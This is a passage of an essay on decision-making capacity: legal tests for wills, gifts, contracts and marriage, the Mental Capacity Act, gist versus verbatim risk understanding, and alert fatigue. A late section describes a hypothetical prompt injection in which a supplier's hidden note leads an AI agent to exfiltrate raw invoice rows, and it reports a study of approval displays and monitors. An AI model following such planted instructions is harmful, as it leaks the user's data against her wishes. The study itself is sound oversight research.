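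To prevent such disputes, a judge named Templeman proposed in 1975 that a doctor should witness and approve the will of anyone old and infirm. He called this a "golden if tactless rule". After Lord Templeman died, his younger son and daughter-in-law argued that he must have lost his memory, because he had not suggested a medical examination before making his own will. The judge in that case upheld the will and remarked that people who give good advice do not always follow it. The golden rule calls for more evidence when the testator is frail, however little money is involved.

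England also has a second test. The Court of Protection can make a will for a living person who can't make one, and it judges her capacity under the Mental Capacity Act 2005. Judges assessing capacity after a testator's death use *Banks*. The Law Commission found no logical reason for the difference and recommended using the Act's test for both. It also recommended official guidance to explain the *Banks* elements, a statutory presumption that testators have capacity, and a code of practice to replace the golden rule.

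The Commission concluded that the standard would be neither higher nor lower, "just slightly different", and expects the change to affect the result only for people at the margins of capacity. Under the Act, a person must be able to understand the reasonably foreseeable consequences of her decision, whereas Nelsons' *The Law Commissioner's Update To The Wills Act 1837* notes that *Banks* requires her to understand only the immediate ones. Suppose Edith leaves her house to her son and knows that he will own it, but can't follow that her daughter may then have to pay the tax on the estate. She could pass under *Banks* and fail under the Act. A testator whose illness had changed her feelings about her children could fail under *Banks* and pass under the Act, which does not mention a testator's affections.

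During the consultation, the Bar Council, which represents barristers, called it a "serious mistake" to apply the Act's test to wills that people have already made. It asked why the guidance should explain *Banks* if *Banks* was the wrong test, and why the Commission should drop it if it was the right one. The Commission replied that the old cases will still show what information matters when someone makes a will. That covers information about the estate and the people with claims on it, but the fourth element of *Banks* concerns distorted feelings, which are not information. The Society of Legal Scholars (SLS) cited *Key v Key* (2010), in which a man's grief after his wife's death was enough for the fourth element to apply. Under *Banks*, judges can therefore take account of grief like Donna's, which the four-abilities model handles badly, and they could lose that option if they moved to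 the Act's test.

The government has not decided. The responsible minister, Sarah Sackman, welcomed the Commission's report and promised to consider it in detail. A full response was due within a year, according to the National Law Review's *One Year and Counting* (2026). In June 2026 she told the House of Commons that the government would respond "in due course". Macfarlanes' *The Justice And Home Affairs Committee Calls Out The Government Delays* (2026) reports that the chair of a House of Lords committee wrote to her that October to say a response was now due, and that there was still none in mid-November. *Banks* therefore remains the test for a dead person's will.

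### Gifts and contracts

The leading English case on gifts is *Re Beaney* (1978), in which a mother with dementia had transferred her house, her only valuable asset, to one of her children. The judge asked whether she could have understood the transaction if somebody had fully explained it to her. The High Court's *Corinne Blythe v Stephanie Blythe* (2023) quotes his account of how much understanding a gift requires. A low degree is enough if the gift is trivial compared with the donor's other assets. Giving away the donor's only valuable asset requires as much understanding as making a will, including an understanding of what other people might claim. The mother would have had to understand that she was giving up her house, leaving little of value to pass under her will, and preferring one child to the others.

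This looks like a scale based on stakes, because the understanding required depends on the gift's share of what the donor owns. A millionaire needs less understanding to give away £200,000 than a pensioner does, although the two transfers are equally easy to explain. The stakes also depend on the individual donor, much as Roberts measures risk by the patient's own values. But someone who gives away nearly everything is in effect making a will, so she has to consider the same things as a testator, while someone who gives her niece £50 needn't consider her other relatives. The size of the gift therefore determines how much information is relevant, and much of the added difficulty comes from complexity.

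The rule is less helpful for gifts between the two extremes. Roland Blythe, whose psychiatrist had diagnosed dementia in 2013, transferred £200,000 to his daughter Corinne in September 2015 so that she could buy her council home. He died two years later leaving about £239,000, which his will divided equally between Corinne, her sister Stephanie and their brother. Without the gift, each share might have been about £146,000 before costs, rather than £80,000. Stephanie claimed that he had lacked capacity to make the gift. *Beaney* does not set the exact point at which a donor has to start thinking about his other children, but he surely should when a gift takes away almost half of what they would inherit.

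The size of a gift can also affect who must prove whether it was made freely. If the donor trusted the recipient, and the gift is too large to be explained by ordinary motives such as affection or charity, the recipient must show that she did not take unfair advantage. Someone challenging a small gift must prove that the recipient used her influence. This resembles the risk-evidence scale, on which higher stakes require stronger evidence of the same ability, but it concerns whether the donor acted freely, not whether he was able to decide. Courts do not presume undue influence over wills in this way, but the Law Commission proposes letting them infer it when there are reasonable grounds to suspect it.

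For contracts, the High Court of Australia held in *Gibbons v Wright* (1954) that each party must be able to understand the general nature of the transaction when somebody explains it. The capacity required is "relative to the particular transaction". A woman who buys a second-hand car needs to understand that she is paying money for a car. If she guarantees her son's business debts, she needs to understand that she could lose her house if he doesn't repay them. The guarantee is both more complicated and riskier than the car purchase, so cases like hers can't show whether complexity or risk raises the capacity required. The test's wording refers only to the nature of the transaction, which suggests that complexity does.

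A person may have capacity to enter a contract that he could not have understood without advice. The law firm Griffin Law describes an English contract case in which the question was whether the person could have understood the transaction, even if he did not. He was allowed help, but he had to be able to realise that he needed advice, find and instruct a suitable adviser, and make a decision based on the advice.

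Since *Imperial Loan Co v Stone* (1892), English courts have held a person who lacked capacity to her contract unless the other party knew of her incapacity. In *Dunhill v Burgin* (2014), the Supreme Court stated the rule so that it also covers a party who ought to have known. If a dealer sells a car at the usual price to a woman whose dementia he has no way of noticing, she has to pay for it. If her neighbour knows about her dementia and buys her piano, her representative can have the sale undone. The rule decides who bears the loss when someone lacks capacity, without changing the ability required. Someone who receives a gift has a weaker claim to protection because he has paid nothing, but English judges have not settled whether a gift by a person without capacity is void from the start or only open to challenge.

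### Marriage

*Re Park* (1954) shows how much the tests for capacity to marry and to make a will can differ. Mr Park made a will in 1948. On 30 May 1949 he married at 11 in the morning and made another will at 2.45 that afternoon. According to the law firm Shoosmiths, his widow later claimed his estate, arguing that the marriage had revoked the 1948 will, and the main beneficiary of that will replied that Mr Park had lacked the capacity to marry. A jury in an earlier case had found him incapable of making the afternoon will.

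The law report summary in ICLR's *In The Estate of Park Decd; Park v Park* records that the jury's finding did not bind the court when it considered the marriage. *In re Estate of Park (deceased), Park v Park* quotes Lord Justice Singleton's judgment, which required only that a man be able to appreciate that marriage involves "the responsibilities normally attaching to marriage". The Court of Appeal upheld the marriage, so Mr Park died without a valid will and his widow could inherit under the rules for people who leave none.

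The natural explanation for the different verdicts is that making a will is more complex than marrying. To make a will, Mr Park had to keep his property and several people's claims in mind, while almost everyone knows roughly what it means to be married. The stakes can't explain the difference. By cancelling the earlier will, the marriage did more than the afternoon's will to decide who got his property, and it also changed his domestic life. The evidence can't easily explain it either, since both events happened within four hours.

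The test for capacity to marry is simple partly because judges left so much out of it. Marriage has complicated financial effects, and courts would find many more people incapable of marrying if people had to understand those effects. The daughter of a man known as DMM tried to stop his wedding because he might be unable to make a new will afterwards. The law firm Hugh James reports that he had assets of more than £1.7 million and that she asked the judge to decide whether he had to understand that marrying would revoke his will. The court found that he had the capacity to marry. According to another firm, Kingsley Napley, the court had evidence that he understood that his children might receive less and his new wife more.

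The low test for capacity to marry is well justified because a demanding one would prevent many people with learning disabilities or dementia from marrying people they love. It also exposes some of them to abuse. Mondaq's *Predatory Marriage And The Case For Reform* describes Joan Blass, whose doctors diagnosed vascular dementia in 2011. She married a man 24 years her junior in October 2015, without her family's knowledge, and died five months later at 91. The marriage revoked her will, although a person in her condition might well have lacked the capacity to make a new one.

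The Law Commission proposes abolishing the rule that marriage revokes a will. The threshold for capacity to marry would stay the same, but a marriage that someone entered for money would do less damage. This is better than raising the threshold, because it protects people like Mrs Blass without preventing anyone from marrying. Some financial risk would remain, since spouses could still claim reasonable provision from the estate.

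A will usually requires more capacity than a marriage, but the tests cover different information, so a person could in principle pass the one for wills and fail the one for marriage. A man might know exactly what he owns and whom he wants to have it, yet be unable to understand what living with a wife would involve. The law firm Howard Kennedy describes a case in which a man had made a valid will, though he couldn't manage his affairs, and the judge, Mostyn, was asked to declare that he lacked the capacity to marry.

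### Complexity in California

One part of California's Probate Code covers capacity for many acts. Section 810 presumes that everyone has capacity. Under section 811, a judge can't find someone incapable because of a diagnosis alone. There must be evidence of a deficit in a mental function, such as attention or reasoning, that significantly impairs her ability to understand and appreciate the consequences of the particular act. Section 812 requires her to understand, as far as relevant, the rights and duties that the decision affects, its probable consequences, and its significant risks, benefits and reasonable alternatives. Section 813 covers consent to medical treatment. Wills have a different test, which resembles the one in *Banks* and which Californian judges regard as easy to meet.

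Many Californians leave their property through a trust, in which one person holds property for others. A trust can be as simple as a will or much more complicated. In *Andersen v Hunt* (2011), a man had amended his trust to give his long-time companion a share. The appeal court applied the easier test for wills because the amendments did little more than set out who got what percentage, which made them close to a will in content and complexity. In *Lintz v Lintz* (2014), the documents dealt with a married couple's shared property, income for the surviving spouse, and several new trusts to be created when that spouse died. The court held that the documents were more complex than a will and that the tests in sections 810 to 812 applied.

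These cases are the clearest legal support for Mellgard and Gligorov's view that complexity, not severity, should affect the threshold. An elaborate trust requires more ability than a simple amendment, even if both give the same companion half of the estate. Oddly, this means a lawyer can lower the threshold by drafting a shorter document. That is reasonable if the client really has less to understand, but troubling if the lawyer has only hidden the difficult parts. The approach also gives no extra protection to someone who makes a simple but severe change, such as disinheriting all her children.

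### Medical treatment before the Mental Capacity Act

English law came closest to adopting the risk-ability scale in cases about medical treatment. In *Re T* (1992), a young pregnant woman who had been in a car accident refused a blood transfusion after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The Court of Appeal allowed the doctors to give her blood, largely because of her mother's influence and her own poor condition. Lord Donaldson said that when doctors assess a patient's capacity, "the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required".

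In *Re MB* (1997), a woman agreed to a Caesarean but panicked at the anaesthetic needle. Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss repeated Lord Donaldson's principle, and the court found that panic had temporarily taken away the woman's capacity. In neither this case nor Lord Donaldson's did a judge find that a patient understood her situation well enough for a minor decision but too poorly for a grave one. The mother's influence in the earlier case and the panic in *Re MB* would have been good reasons for concern even if less had been at stake, so the principle affected the outcomes less than its fame suggests.

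### What the Mental Capacity Act requires

Since 2007, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 has governed most decisions about health, welfare and money made on behalf of people aged 16 or over in England and Wales who can't decide for themselves. It presumes that people have capacity and forbids treating a person as incapable merely because her decision is unwise. Under the Act, a person can make a decision only if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, and communicate her decision.

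A person's inability to decide must also result from an impairment of the mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it functions. A man who refuses surgery because he never bothers to think about consequences doesn't lack capacity under the Act unless such an impairment is the reason. This protects careless people from having to prove their capacity, but it is also open to the UN committee's objection that such tests discriminate.

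The Act's list of abilities differs a little from Appelbaum and Grisso's in that it includes retention and does not name appreciation. When a patient disbelieves his diagnosis, an assessor therefore usually has to ask whether the patient can understand, or use and weigh, the information about it.

The Act does not mention any scale of risk. Shipsides and colleagues show from its history that it adopts neither of the two scales that philosophers have argued about. In 1993 the Law Commission, whose work led to the Act, first suggested that graver decisions might require more understanding, as *Re T* had held. In a second paper that year it had "some difficulty" with the idea of a greater capacity, and decided that a person should only ever need to understand the information in broad terms, though some decisions involve more information than others. Its draft bill took the same position. Parliament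 changed some of the drafting but did not bring back a higher level of ability for dangerous decisions.

The case against the risk-evidence scale depends on *Re B* (2008), a House of Lords ruling about taking a child into care. The Act says that courts must decide questions of capacity on the balance of probabilities, which means deciding what is more likely than not. When the Commission recommended this standard, it believed that judges would require stronger proof when the consequences were more serious. The House of Lords later held in *Re B* that there is one civil standard of proof and that the seriousness of the consequences does not change it. Judges in the Court of Protection have followed that ruling.

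An assessor thought Walter 60 per cent likely to have capacity. On the risk-evidence scale, that was not enough to let him refuse antibiotics for a probably fatal infection. A court applying the Act to the same evidence would have to find that he had capacity, because that was more likely than not, and he could refuse the antibiotics.

### Three ways the Act still responds to risk

Shipsides and colleagues argue that the Act still takes account of risk, first through its definition of relevant information, which includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding one way or another, or of not deciding. Of the two men with head injuries who each want to make a speculative investment, the one risking a small sum has little to understand. The one risking nearly all his savings has to understand what care he may need in future, what it will cost, and how he would pay for it if the investment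 failed. He may therefore lack capacity when the other man has it, even if their abilities are the same and the judge treats them the same way.

The relevant information covers every possible decision, so a patient has to understand the same things whether she accepts or refuses treatment. The Act therefore avoids the asymmetry between consent and refusal. It also avoids Elyn Saks's question about who should define harm, because the assessor asks whether the person can understand the consequences and does not have to judge whether they are good or bad. Judges still have to choose which consequences are relevant, as they did with marriage, and a cautious judge could make the test harder to pass by adding to the list.

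The main weakness of this way of allowing for risk is that it works only when a dangerous decision is also complicated, as Shipsides and colleagues acknowledge. A patient like Walter may need to understand very little to refuse his antibiotics.

The second way, the risk-investment scale, suits that patient better, because an assessor can examine him more thoroughly without changing the level of ability required or the standard of proof. The Act's original Code of Practice suggests involving a professional when a decision is complicated or has serious consequences. The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Arskaya v Ukraine* (2013), where a man with symptoms of a mental disorder repeatedly refused life-saving treatment and his doctors accepted his refusals without questioning his capacity. The court found that this violated his right to life, because the doctors should have settled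 the question before relying on his refusal.

In *Traskunova v Russia* (2022), the court criticised doctors for accepting a mentally ill woman's consent too readily. Her illness had worsened during a drug trial, but they enrolled her in a second one without checking whether she could still decide to take part, and she died after participating. The case matters because she had agreed to what the doctors proposed. If danger is the reason to assess capacity carefully, doctors should also assess impaired patients who agree to something dangerous.

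If a patient's capacity is still in doubt after several interviews, the assessor decides on the balance of probabilities. But the risk-investment scale gives no guidance on how much effort is enough, and an assessor could use it to wear a patient down by returning until he gives the answer she wants. She could avoid this by deciding beforehand what further evidence would change her mind.

Shipsides and colleagues base a third approach on section 5 of the Act, which protects people who provide care or treatment without going to court. A nurse is protected if she has taken reasonable steps to establish whether the patient has capacity, and reasonably believes that he lacks it and that treating him is in his best interests. What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances, and Shipsides and colleagues think that in an emergency she needs fairly little evidence of incapacity to save a patient's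 life, but more evidence of capacity before letting him refuse.

That is very close to the risk-evidence scale. Shipsides and colleagues can fairly say that a court would apply a fixed standard, but few cases reach court, so a patient who would win there may already have been treated despite his refusal. In an emergency this is hard to avoid, because delay can be fatal and a mistaken refusal can't be undone. The justification weakens when there is time for a proper assessment, and a reasonable nurse should then find out more before she overrules him. Under the Act, then, a court must keep the standard of proof fixed, but ward staff may act on a belief that is reasonable partly because of the danger.

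The table lists the tests and what makes each one harder to meet. Entries apply to England and Wales unless otherwise stated.

| Act | Test | Source | What raises the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a will | Able to understand the will, the estate and the claims on it, with no disorder distorting understanding or affections | *Banks v Goodfellow* (1870) | A more complicated estate or family |
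| Making a gift | Able to understand the gift when someone fully explains it | *Re Beaney* (1978) | The gift's share of the donor's assets, which makes other people's claims relevant |
| Making a contract | Able to understand the general nature of the transaction when someone explains it | *Gibbons v Wright* (Australia, 1954) | A more complicated transaction |
| Marrying | Able to appreciate the responsibilities normally attaching to marriage | *Re Park* (1954) | Very little, even when the marriage revokes a will |
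| Making or amending a trust in California | As for a will if the document is simple; otherwise able to understand its effects, risks and alternatives | Probate Code sections 810 to 812; *Andersen v Hunt* (2011); *Lintz v Lintz* (2014) | A more complex document |
| Medical treatment before the 2005 Act | Capacity "commensurate with the gravity" of the decision | *Re T* (1992) | More serious consequences |
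| Medical treatment under the 2005 Act | Able to understand, retain, and use or weigh the information, and to communicate a decision; any inability must result from an impairment | Mental Capacity Act 2005 | More consequences to understand; danger calls for a more thorough assessment |

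## Gist and verbatim understanding in informed approval

Informed approval depends on what a person has understood, as well as on her ability to understand, which is one of the four abilities. The Law Commission's standard requires understanding the relevant information in broad terms but does not specify how much detail that includes. For example, before an operation with a 2 per cent risk of stroke, a patient might have to know the figure, that the risk is small, or only that there is a risk.

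Psychologists call the exact words and numbers in a message verbatim information, and its bottom-line meaning the gist. Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory is the best-developed account of how people use the two.

### Fuzzy-trace theory

Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that two people in a hundred have a stroke because of an operation. According to the theory, the patient forms two separate kinds of memory at once, one of the surgeon's words and figures and one of what they mean to her. She usually stores several meanings that differ in precision, such as "this could give me a stroke" and "a stroke is less likely with the operation than without it". Because the memories are separate, she can forget the number but remember the meaning, or remember the number without ever having understood what it meant.

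Verbatim memory fades sooner than gist, but the theory also claims that adults decide mostly on the gist even while they still have the figures in front of them. *A Theory of Medical Decision Making and Health* (Reyna, 2008) bases its account of how patients choose on this claim. In this account, people start with the crudest distinction that separates their options, such as some risk against no risk. If both options carry some risk, they compare which is higher. They turn to exact quantities only when the cruder comparisons don't help. Reyna thinks people rely on gist more as they gain experience, so she regards it as a mature way of thinking rather than a lazy one.

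In a famous choice problem, one health programme will certainly save 200 of 600 people, and another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, but most people choose the certain one. When the description gives deaths instead, so that either 400 people will certainly die or there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will, most people choose the gamble. Reyna's explanation is that people simplify the first version to a choice between saving some people and saving either some or none, and the second to a choice between some people dying and either some or none dying. Other theories explain the reversal by how people value gains and losses, so it does not prove Reyna's explanation.

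Experiments on memory give more direct support. *A new intuitionism* (Reyna, 2012) reviews findings that link worse verbatim memory to better reasoning. In a study of official safety information about medicines, older patients who knew the drugs remembered the wording less well than younger adults but were better at telling true statements from false ones. They also misremembered some of their own inferences as explicit statements in the text.

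### Patients waiting for carotid surgery

Carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a narrowed artery in the neck, lowers the long-term risk of a stroke but can also cause one. Lloyd, Hayes and colleagues (2001), in *The Role of Risk and Benefit Perception in Informed Consent for Surgery*, surveyed 71 patients on a waiting list in Leicester, a month after their first consultation. The local risk of a stroke from the operation was 2 per cent, but the patients' estimates ranged from 0 to 65 per cent and averaged about 10. They also put their risk of a stroke without surgery at 57 per cent on average, when the true figure was 22. When the researchers asked some of them again on the day before the operation, their estimates of both the risk and the benefit had risen.

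On average, these patients were badly wrong about the figures but roughly right about the meaning. They thought the operation was risky and leaving the artery alone was much riskier. But the averages hide the patients whose consent is most doubtful. At least one thought there was no risk. Others thought the operation would add more risk than it removed, so by their own estimates they had agreed to something that would do them more harm than good.

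Lloyd and colleagues concluded that most of the patients had failed to understand the risks and benefits, and that some of their answers appeared to contradict fuzzy-trace theory. The survey may exaggerate the confusion because it asked for percentages, and a patient who remembers only that the risk was small has to make up a number. But a patient who answered 65 per cent probably had not remembered the risk as small.

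In the same issue of the journal, Reyna and Hamilton (2001), in *The Importance of Memory in Informed Consent for Surgical Risk*, argued that a patient who thinks surgery has no risk can't give truly informed consent, because she doesn't know that she is accepting one. Wilhelms and Reyna (2013), in *Effective Ways to Communicate Risk and Benefit*, compare two patients facing a 2 per cent risk, one who recalls it as 0 per cent and one who recalls it as 10. The first is closer to the true figure and would score higher on a test of memory, but only the second knows that the operation could harm her.

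### Reciting the figure and grasping the point

Dennis and Pauline, two invented patients, are waiting for this operation. Their surgeon has told them both that the operation causes a stroke in 2 patients in 100 and that 22 in 100 have a stroke without it.

A month later, Dennis remembers "2 per cent" at once. When the surgeon asks what that means, he says it is the chance that the operation won't work and he will be back where he started. Pauline has forgotten both figures. She says that the operation could cause the stroke it is meant to prevent, but that she is much more likely to have one if she leaves the artery alone.

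Pauline is better informed, because she can use what she knows. If her daughter is getting married next month, she can ask whether it would be safe to wait, since she would face the operation's risk immediately and gain the benefit over years. Dennis thinks the worst outcome is no improvement, so he has no reason to ask, and he has not accepted the risk he is about to take.

Pauline can do without the figures as long as her gist includes the difference that makes the operation worth having. Suppose that only 3 patients in 100 would have a stroke without surgery. Leaving aside later strokes, the operation would then spare 1 patient in 100 a stroke instead of 20, and many sensible people would turn it down. The operation could still cause the stroke it is meant to prevent, and a stroke would still be more likely without it, but Pauline's "much more likely" would be false.

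### Teaching the gist

If meaning matters more than figures, teaching should focus on meaning. Wolfe, Reyna and their colleagues tried this in teaching about genetic testing for breast cancer risk. Women who inherit certain changes in the BRCA1 or BRCA2 genes have a much higher risk of the disease. A healthy woman who is considering a test needs to understand how a gene, a test result and a cancer are related.

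Their web-based tutor, BRCA Gist, explains this through speech, pictures, video and text, and then discusses it with the woman. *An Intelligent Tutoring System to Help Women Decide About Testing* (Wolfe, Reyna and colleagues, 2012) describes a session of about an hour, with questions such as what someone should do if she learns that she has inherited an altered gene. *Efficacy of a Web-Based Intelligent Tutoring System for Communicating Genetic Risk* (Wolfe, Reyna and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which 410 healthy undergraduate women were randomly assigned to use the tutor, read very similar material from the National Cancer Institute's website, or do an unrelated tutorial.

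Wolfe, Reyna and colleagues (2014) report in *Explaining the Efficacy of the BRCA Gist Intelligent Tutor for Genetic Testing* that the tutor helped women understand genetic testing and make decisions about it. The design is good because the website group separates the effect of the teaching from the effect of the facts, but it doesn't isolate the emphasis on gist, since an hour's conversation also demands more attention than a web page. Wolfe and colleagues ran a further experiment to find out which parts of the tutor produced which results. The students weren't deciding about a test of their own, and a frightened patient may learn less.

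Another trial suggests that figures are hard to teach even to people with good reason to care about them. *iKNOW* reports on 217 women who carried a harmful BRCA variant, some of whom had counselling with an online tool. Six months later, 30.7 per cent of those women understood their breast-cancer risk correctly, compared with 14.7 per cent of the others, although another measure of accuracy showed no significant difference once the researchers allowed for multiple tests. Even with the tool, more than two-thirds of the women had their own risk wrong. If consent required knowing the right number, most of them could not consent to any treatment that depended on it, and few people want so strict a standard.

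### The case for exact figures

A person may not notice that her gist is wrong, because it makes sense to her. Gattellari and colleagues studied cancer patients whose doctors had told them there was no chance of a cure. Eighty per cent reported that there was some chance, and 15 per cent put it at 75 per cent or more. They had misunderstood the gist, not just forgotten a detail. Denial predicted the misunderstanding better than anything about how the doctor had communicated, so a clearer summary might not have helped. Reyna suggests that some patients who talk this way are expressing hope and know that the odds are poor. That may explain why a patient says there is "some chance", but it is a poor explanation for an estimate of 75 per cent or more.

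Small probabilities are especially difficult because the simplest gist of a small risk is often "no risk". *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions* gives as an example the gist that a vaccine's risk is "essentially none (nil)" and its benefits are high. That is a reasonable summary for a flu vaccine. But Reyna and Hamilton say that a patient who rounds a 2 per cent risk of stroke down to nothing can't give informed consent. The theory does not specify when such rounding stops being harmless. Karneboge's experts faced this problem when they left donanemab's small risk of death off their list.

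Rounding is also more dangerous when someone makes the same sort of decision many times. If each of 100 approvals carries an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster every time is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Someone who rounded each risk down to zero would conclude that the total risk was also zero, when it is about 63 per cent.

I expect some patients would object to the surgeon writing the summary. A surgeon who calls a risk "small" has already judged how much it should worry the patient. Patients also interpret words such as "rare" and "likely" very differently. Someone who would have refused an operation with a 4 per cent risk of a complication may agree when the complication is called "rare", and feel cheated afterwards. *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* cites a study by Cozmuta and colleagues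 of icon arrays, which show a risk as a grid of small symbols. Patients were most likely to take a new medicine when the arrays also explained the gist of its risks and benefits. That is a good result if the patients ought to take the medicine, but it doesn't show that they understood it better, since a misleading summary could have had the same effect.

### Testing a gist against the facts

Giving people numbers to interpret on their own doesn't solve the problem. Wilhelms and Reyna describe an experiment in which doctors considered a disease that 10 per cent of people have. A test detects it in 80 per cent of those who have it and correctly clears 80 per cent of those who don't. The doctors had to say whether a patient who tests positive is closer to 30 or to 70 per cent likely to have the disease.

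In a group of 1,000 people, 100 would have the disease, and 80 of them would test positive. Of the 900 without it, 180 would also test positive. So 80 of the 260 people who tested positive would have the disease, or about 31 per cent. Only 31 per cent of the doctors chose the right answer, and secondary-school pupils did about as well. Although the doctors had every figure they needed, most of them would have told a patient who tested positive that she was probably ill when she probably wasn't.

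In another study, doctors did better when they saw the same information as a grid of 100 squares, which showed them the healthy people with positive results. The grid helped them more than a calculator did, even though they had learned the formula. It worked because it made the meaning clear and kept the facts in view.

Supporters of gist can therefore answer the objections by requiring summaries to be true to the figures and open to checking. *The effect of a supplementary (‘gist-based’) information leaflet on colorectal cancer knowledge* describes a cancer-screening leaflet that put "98 out of 100" beside the phrase "most people", so readers who thought that 98 was too few could disagree with the word. In a randomised trial of sex education, Reyna and Mills likewise taught adolescents both the actual chances of catching HIV and the message that it only takes once. Their course improved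 17 of 26 outcomes compared with a control group.

A doctor can also test a gist by asking whether it would still be true if the facts changed enough to change the decision. If it would, the gist fails. Pauline's "could cause the stroke it is meant to prevent" fails on its own, while her "much more likely" passes. The doctor still has to ask the patient for the gist in her own words.

Even so, the summary is not neutral. Reyna responds that a gist prompts people to recall values they already hold and doesn't give them new ones. That is plausible for someone who has always dreaded a stroke, but less so for someone who has never thought about having one. When reasonable patients would draw different conclusions from the same figures, the doctor should offer more than one summary.

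### Approving an AI agent's next step

An approval prompt usually describes only an AI agent's next proposed action. The principal can understand every word and still not understand what she is allowing.

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send her auditor only the summary totals. Instructions that one supplier hid in a note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, and the file name looks ordinary, but the action is forbidden because of where the file came from several steps earlier.

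*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four displays for asking a user's approval. The study recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each display. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six harmless and six that broke the user's instructions. The first display gave a short description of the action, and the second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but put together the ones that mattered. In the invoice example, it stated that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor, but not whether this was allowed.

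| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts stated as a consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

With a plain prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts, which lowered unsafe approvals by 22.5 points. The full log also put the user's instructions back on the screen, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the history and how much from reminding people what they were meant to forbid. Either way, the result is good evidence against relying on a short description that omits the facts a decision depends on.

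The comparison between the last two displays is closer to a test of gist, although Hossain and colleagues did not design it as one. Stating the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by a further 8.3 points. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95 per cent credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The statement probably helped, but with 20 people per display, it may have made no difference. The volunteers also decided about five seconds faster with the statement than with the log.

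When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the consequence statement. That is no worse than the overall rate for either display, but this is the only group of violations in which Hossain and colleagues found no gain from the statement. They suspect that a single sentence compresses too much when data has passed through several files, and they suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account. Thirty decisions per display are too few to settle the matter, but the explanation is plausible, because a reviewer who doesn't see the links has to take the conclusion on trust.

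The study's conditions were also more favorable than those of ordinary use. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had reason to be suspicious, whereas a principal who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them. The researchers made sure that every consequence statement was true, but in practice software has to write these statements. Their monitor relies on recorded events and ignores the agent's account of itself. In a separate test, it flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and gave no verdict on the other six.

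If a violation is missed, the principal could get a reassuring but incomplete summary and have less reason to look further than if she had seen only the log. Hossain and colleagues link every statement in the summary to the events behind it so that she can check it. They also propose a study in which some summaries are deliberately wrong.

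## How approval volume, time pressure and alert fatigue weaken judgment

Working conditions can keep people from using decision-making abilities they have. A hospital doctor may know that two drugs are dangerous together but dismiss a warning about them because it is the thirtieth of her shift. If a colleague stopped her and asked about the drugs, she would answer correctly.

Someone who supervises an AI agent all day may be in the same position, answering hundreds of requests, nearly all of them harmless.

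### Why people stop noticing

Habituation is the tendency to respond less and less to something that keeps happening without consequence. It can make a warning useless even to someone with plenty of time. Too many warnings can also overwhelm a person who has not got used to any of them, because she has too little attention for each. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, treated these as separate hypotheses about why doctors ignore computerised warnings, and called them desensitization and cognitive overload. Switching off an alert that a doctor has already considered would help with desensitization, but an overloaded doctor needs less work or simpler work.

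Rare dangers are also easier to miss. People searching for something, such as weapons in X-rays of luggage, miss a larger share of their targets when targets seldom appear, partly because most of their suspicions are then wrong. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and that nine in ten dangerous requests look suspicious, as does one in 20 harmless ones. Among 10,000 requests, 9 of the 10 dangerous ones will look suspicious, but so will about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of the suspicious requests are dangerous. An approver who investigates them all will find more than 50 false alarms for each danger she catches. This may still be worthwhile if the danger is grave, but daily false alarms give her reason to relax.

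Time pressure makes this worse, because checking a request delays her work now and skipping the check usually costs her nothing.

### Drug-safety alerts

Doctors have had this problem for decades. When a doctor orders a drug that could interact badly with another one the patient takes, the hospital's software shows a warning, which the doctor can override. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8 per cent of these warnings. The rate in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent. The review is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed, but earlier reviews found similar rates.

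A high override rate doesn't prove bad judgment, since many of the warnings are useless. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant. A doctor who overrode every alert would have been right about 44 times out of 48, but she would also have dismissed the four or so that mattered. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75 per cent fewer alerts, and staff accepted more of those that remained.

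The effect of repeated alerts is also hard to interpret. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, each additional alert made an override more likely, which looks like habituation. But the software also showed the alert when a doctor renewed a prescription. If a patient has taken a painkiller for a year without trouble, the doctor has a good reason to override the alert, and that reason gets stronger with each trouble-free renewal.

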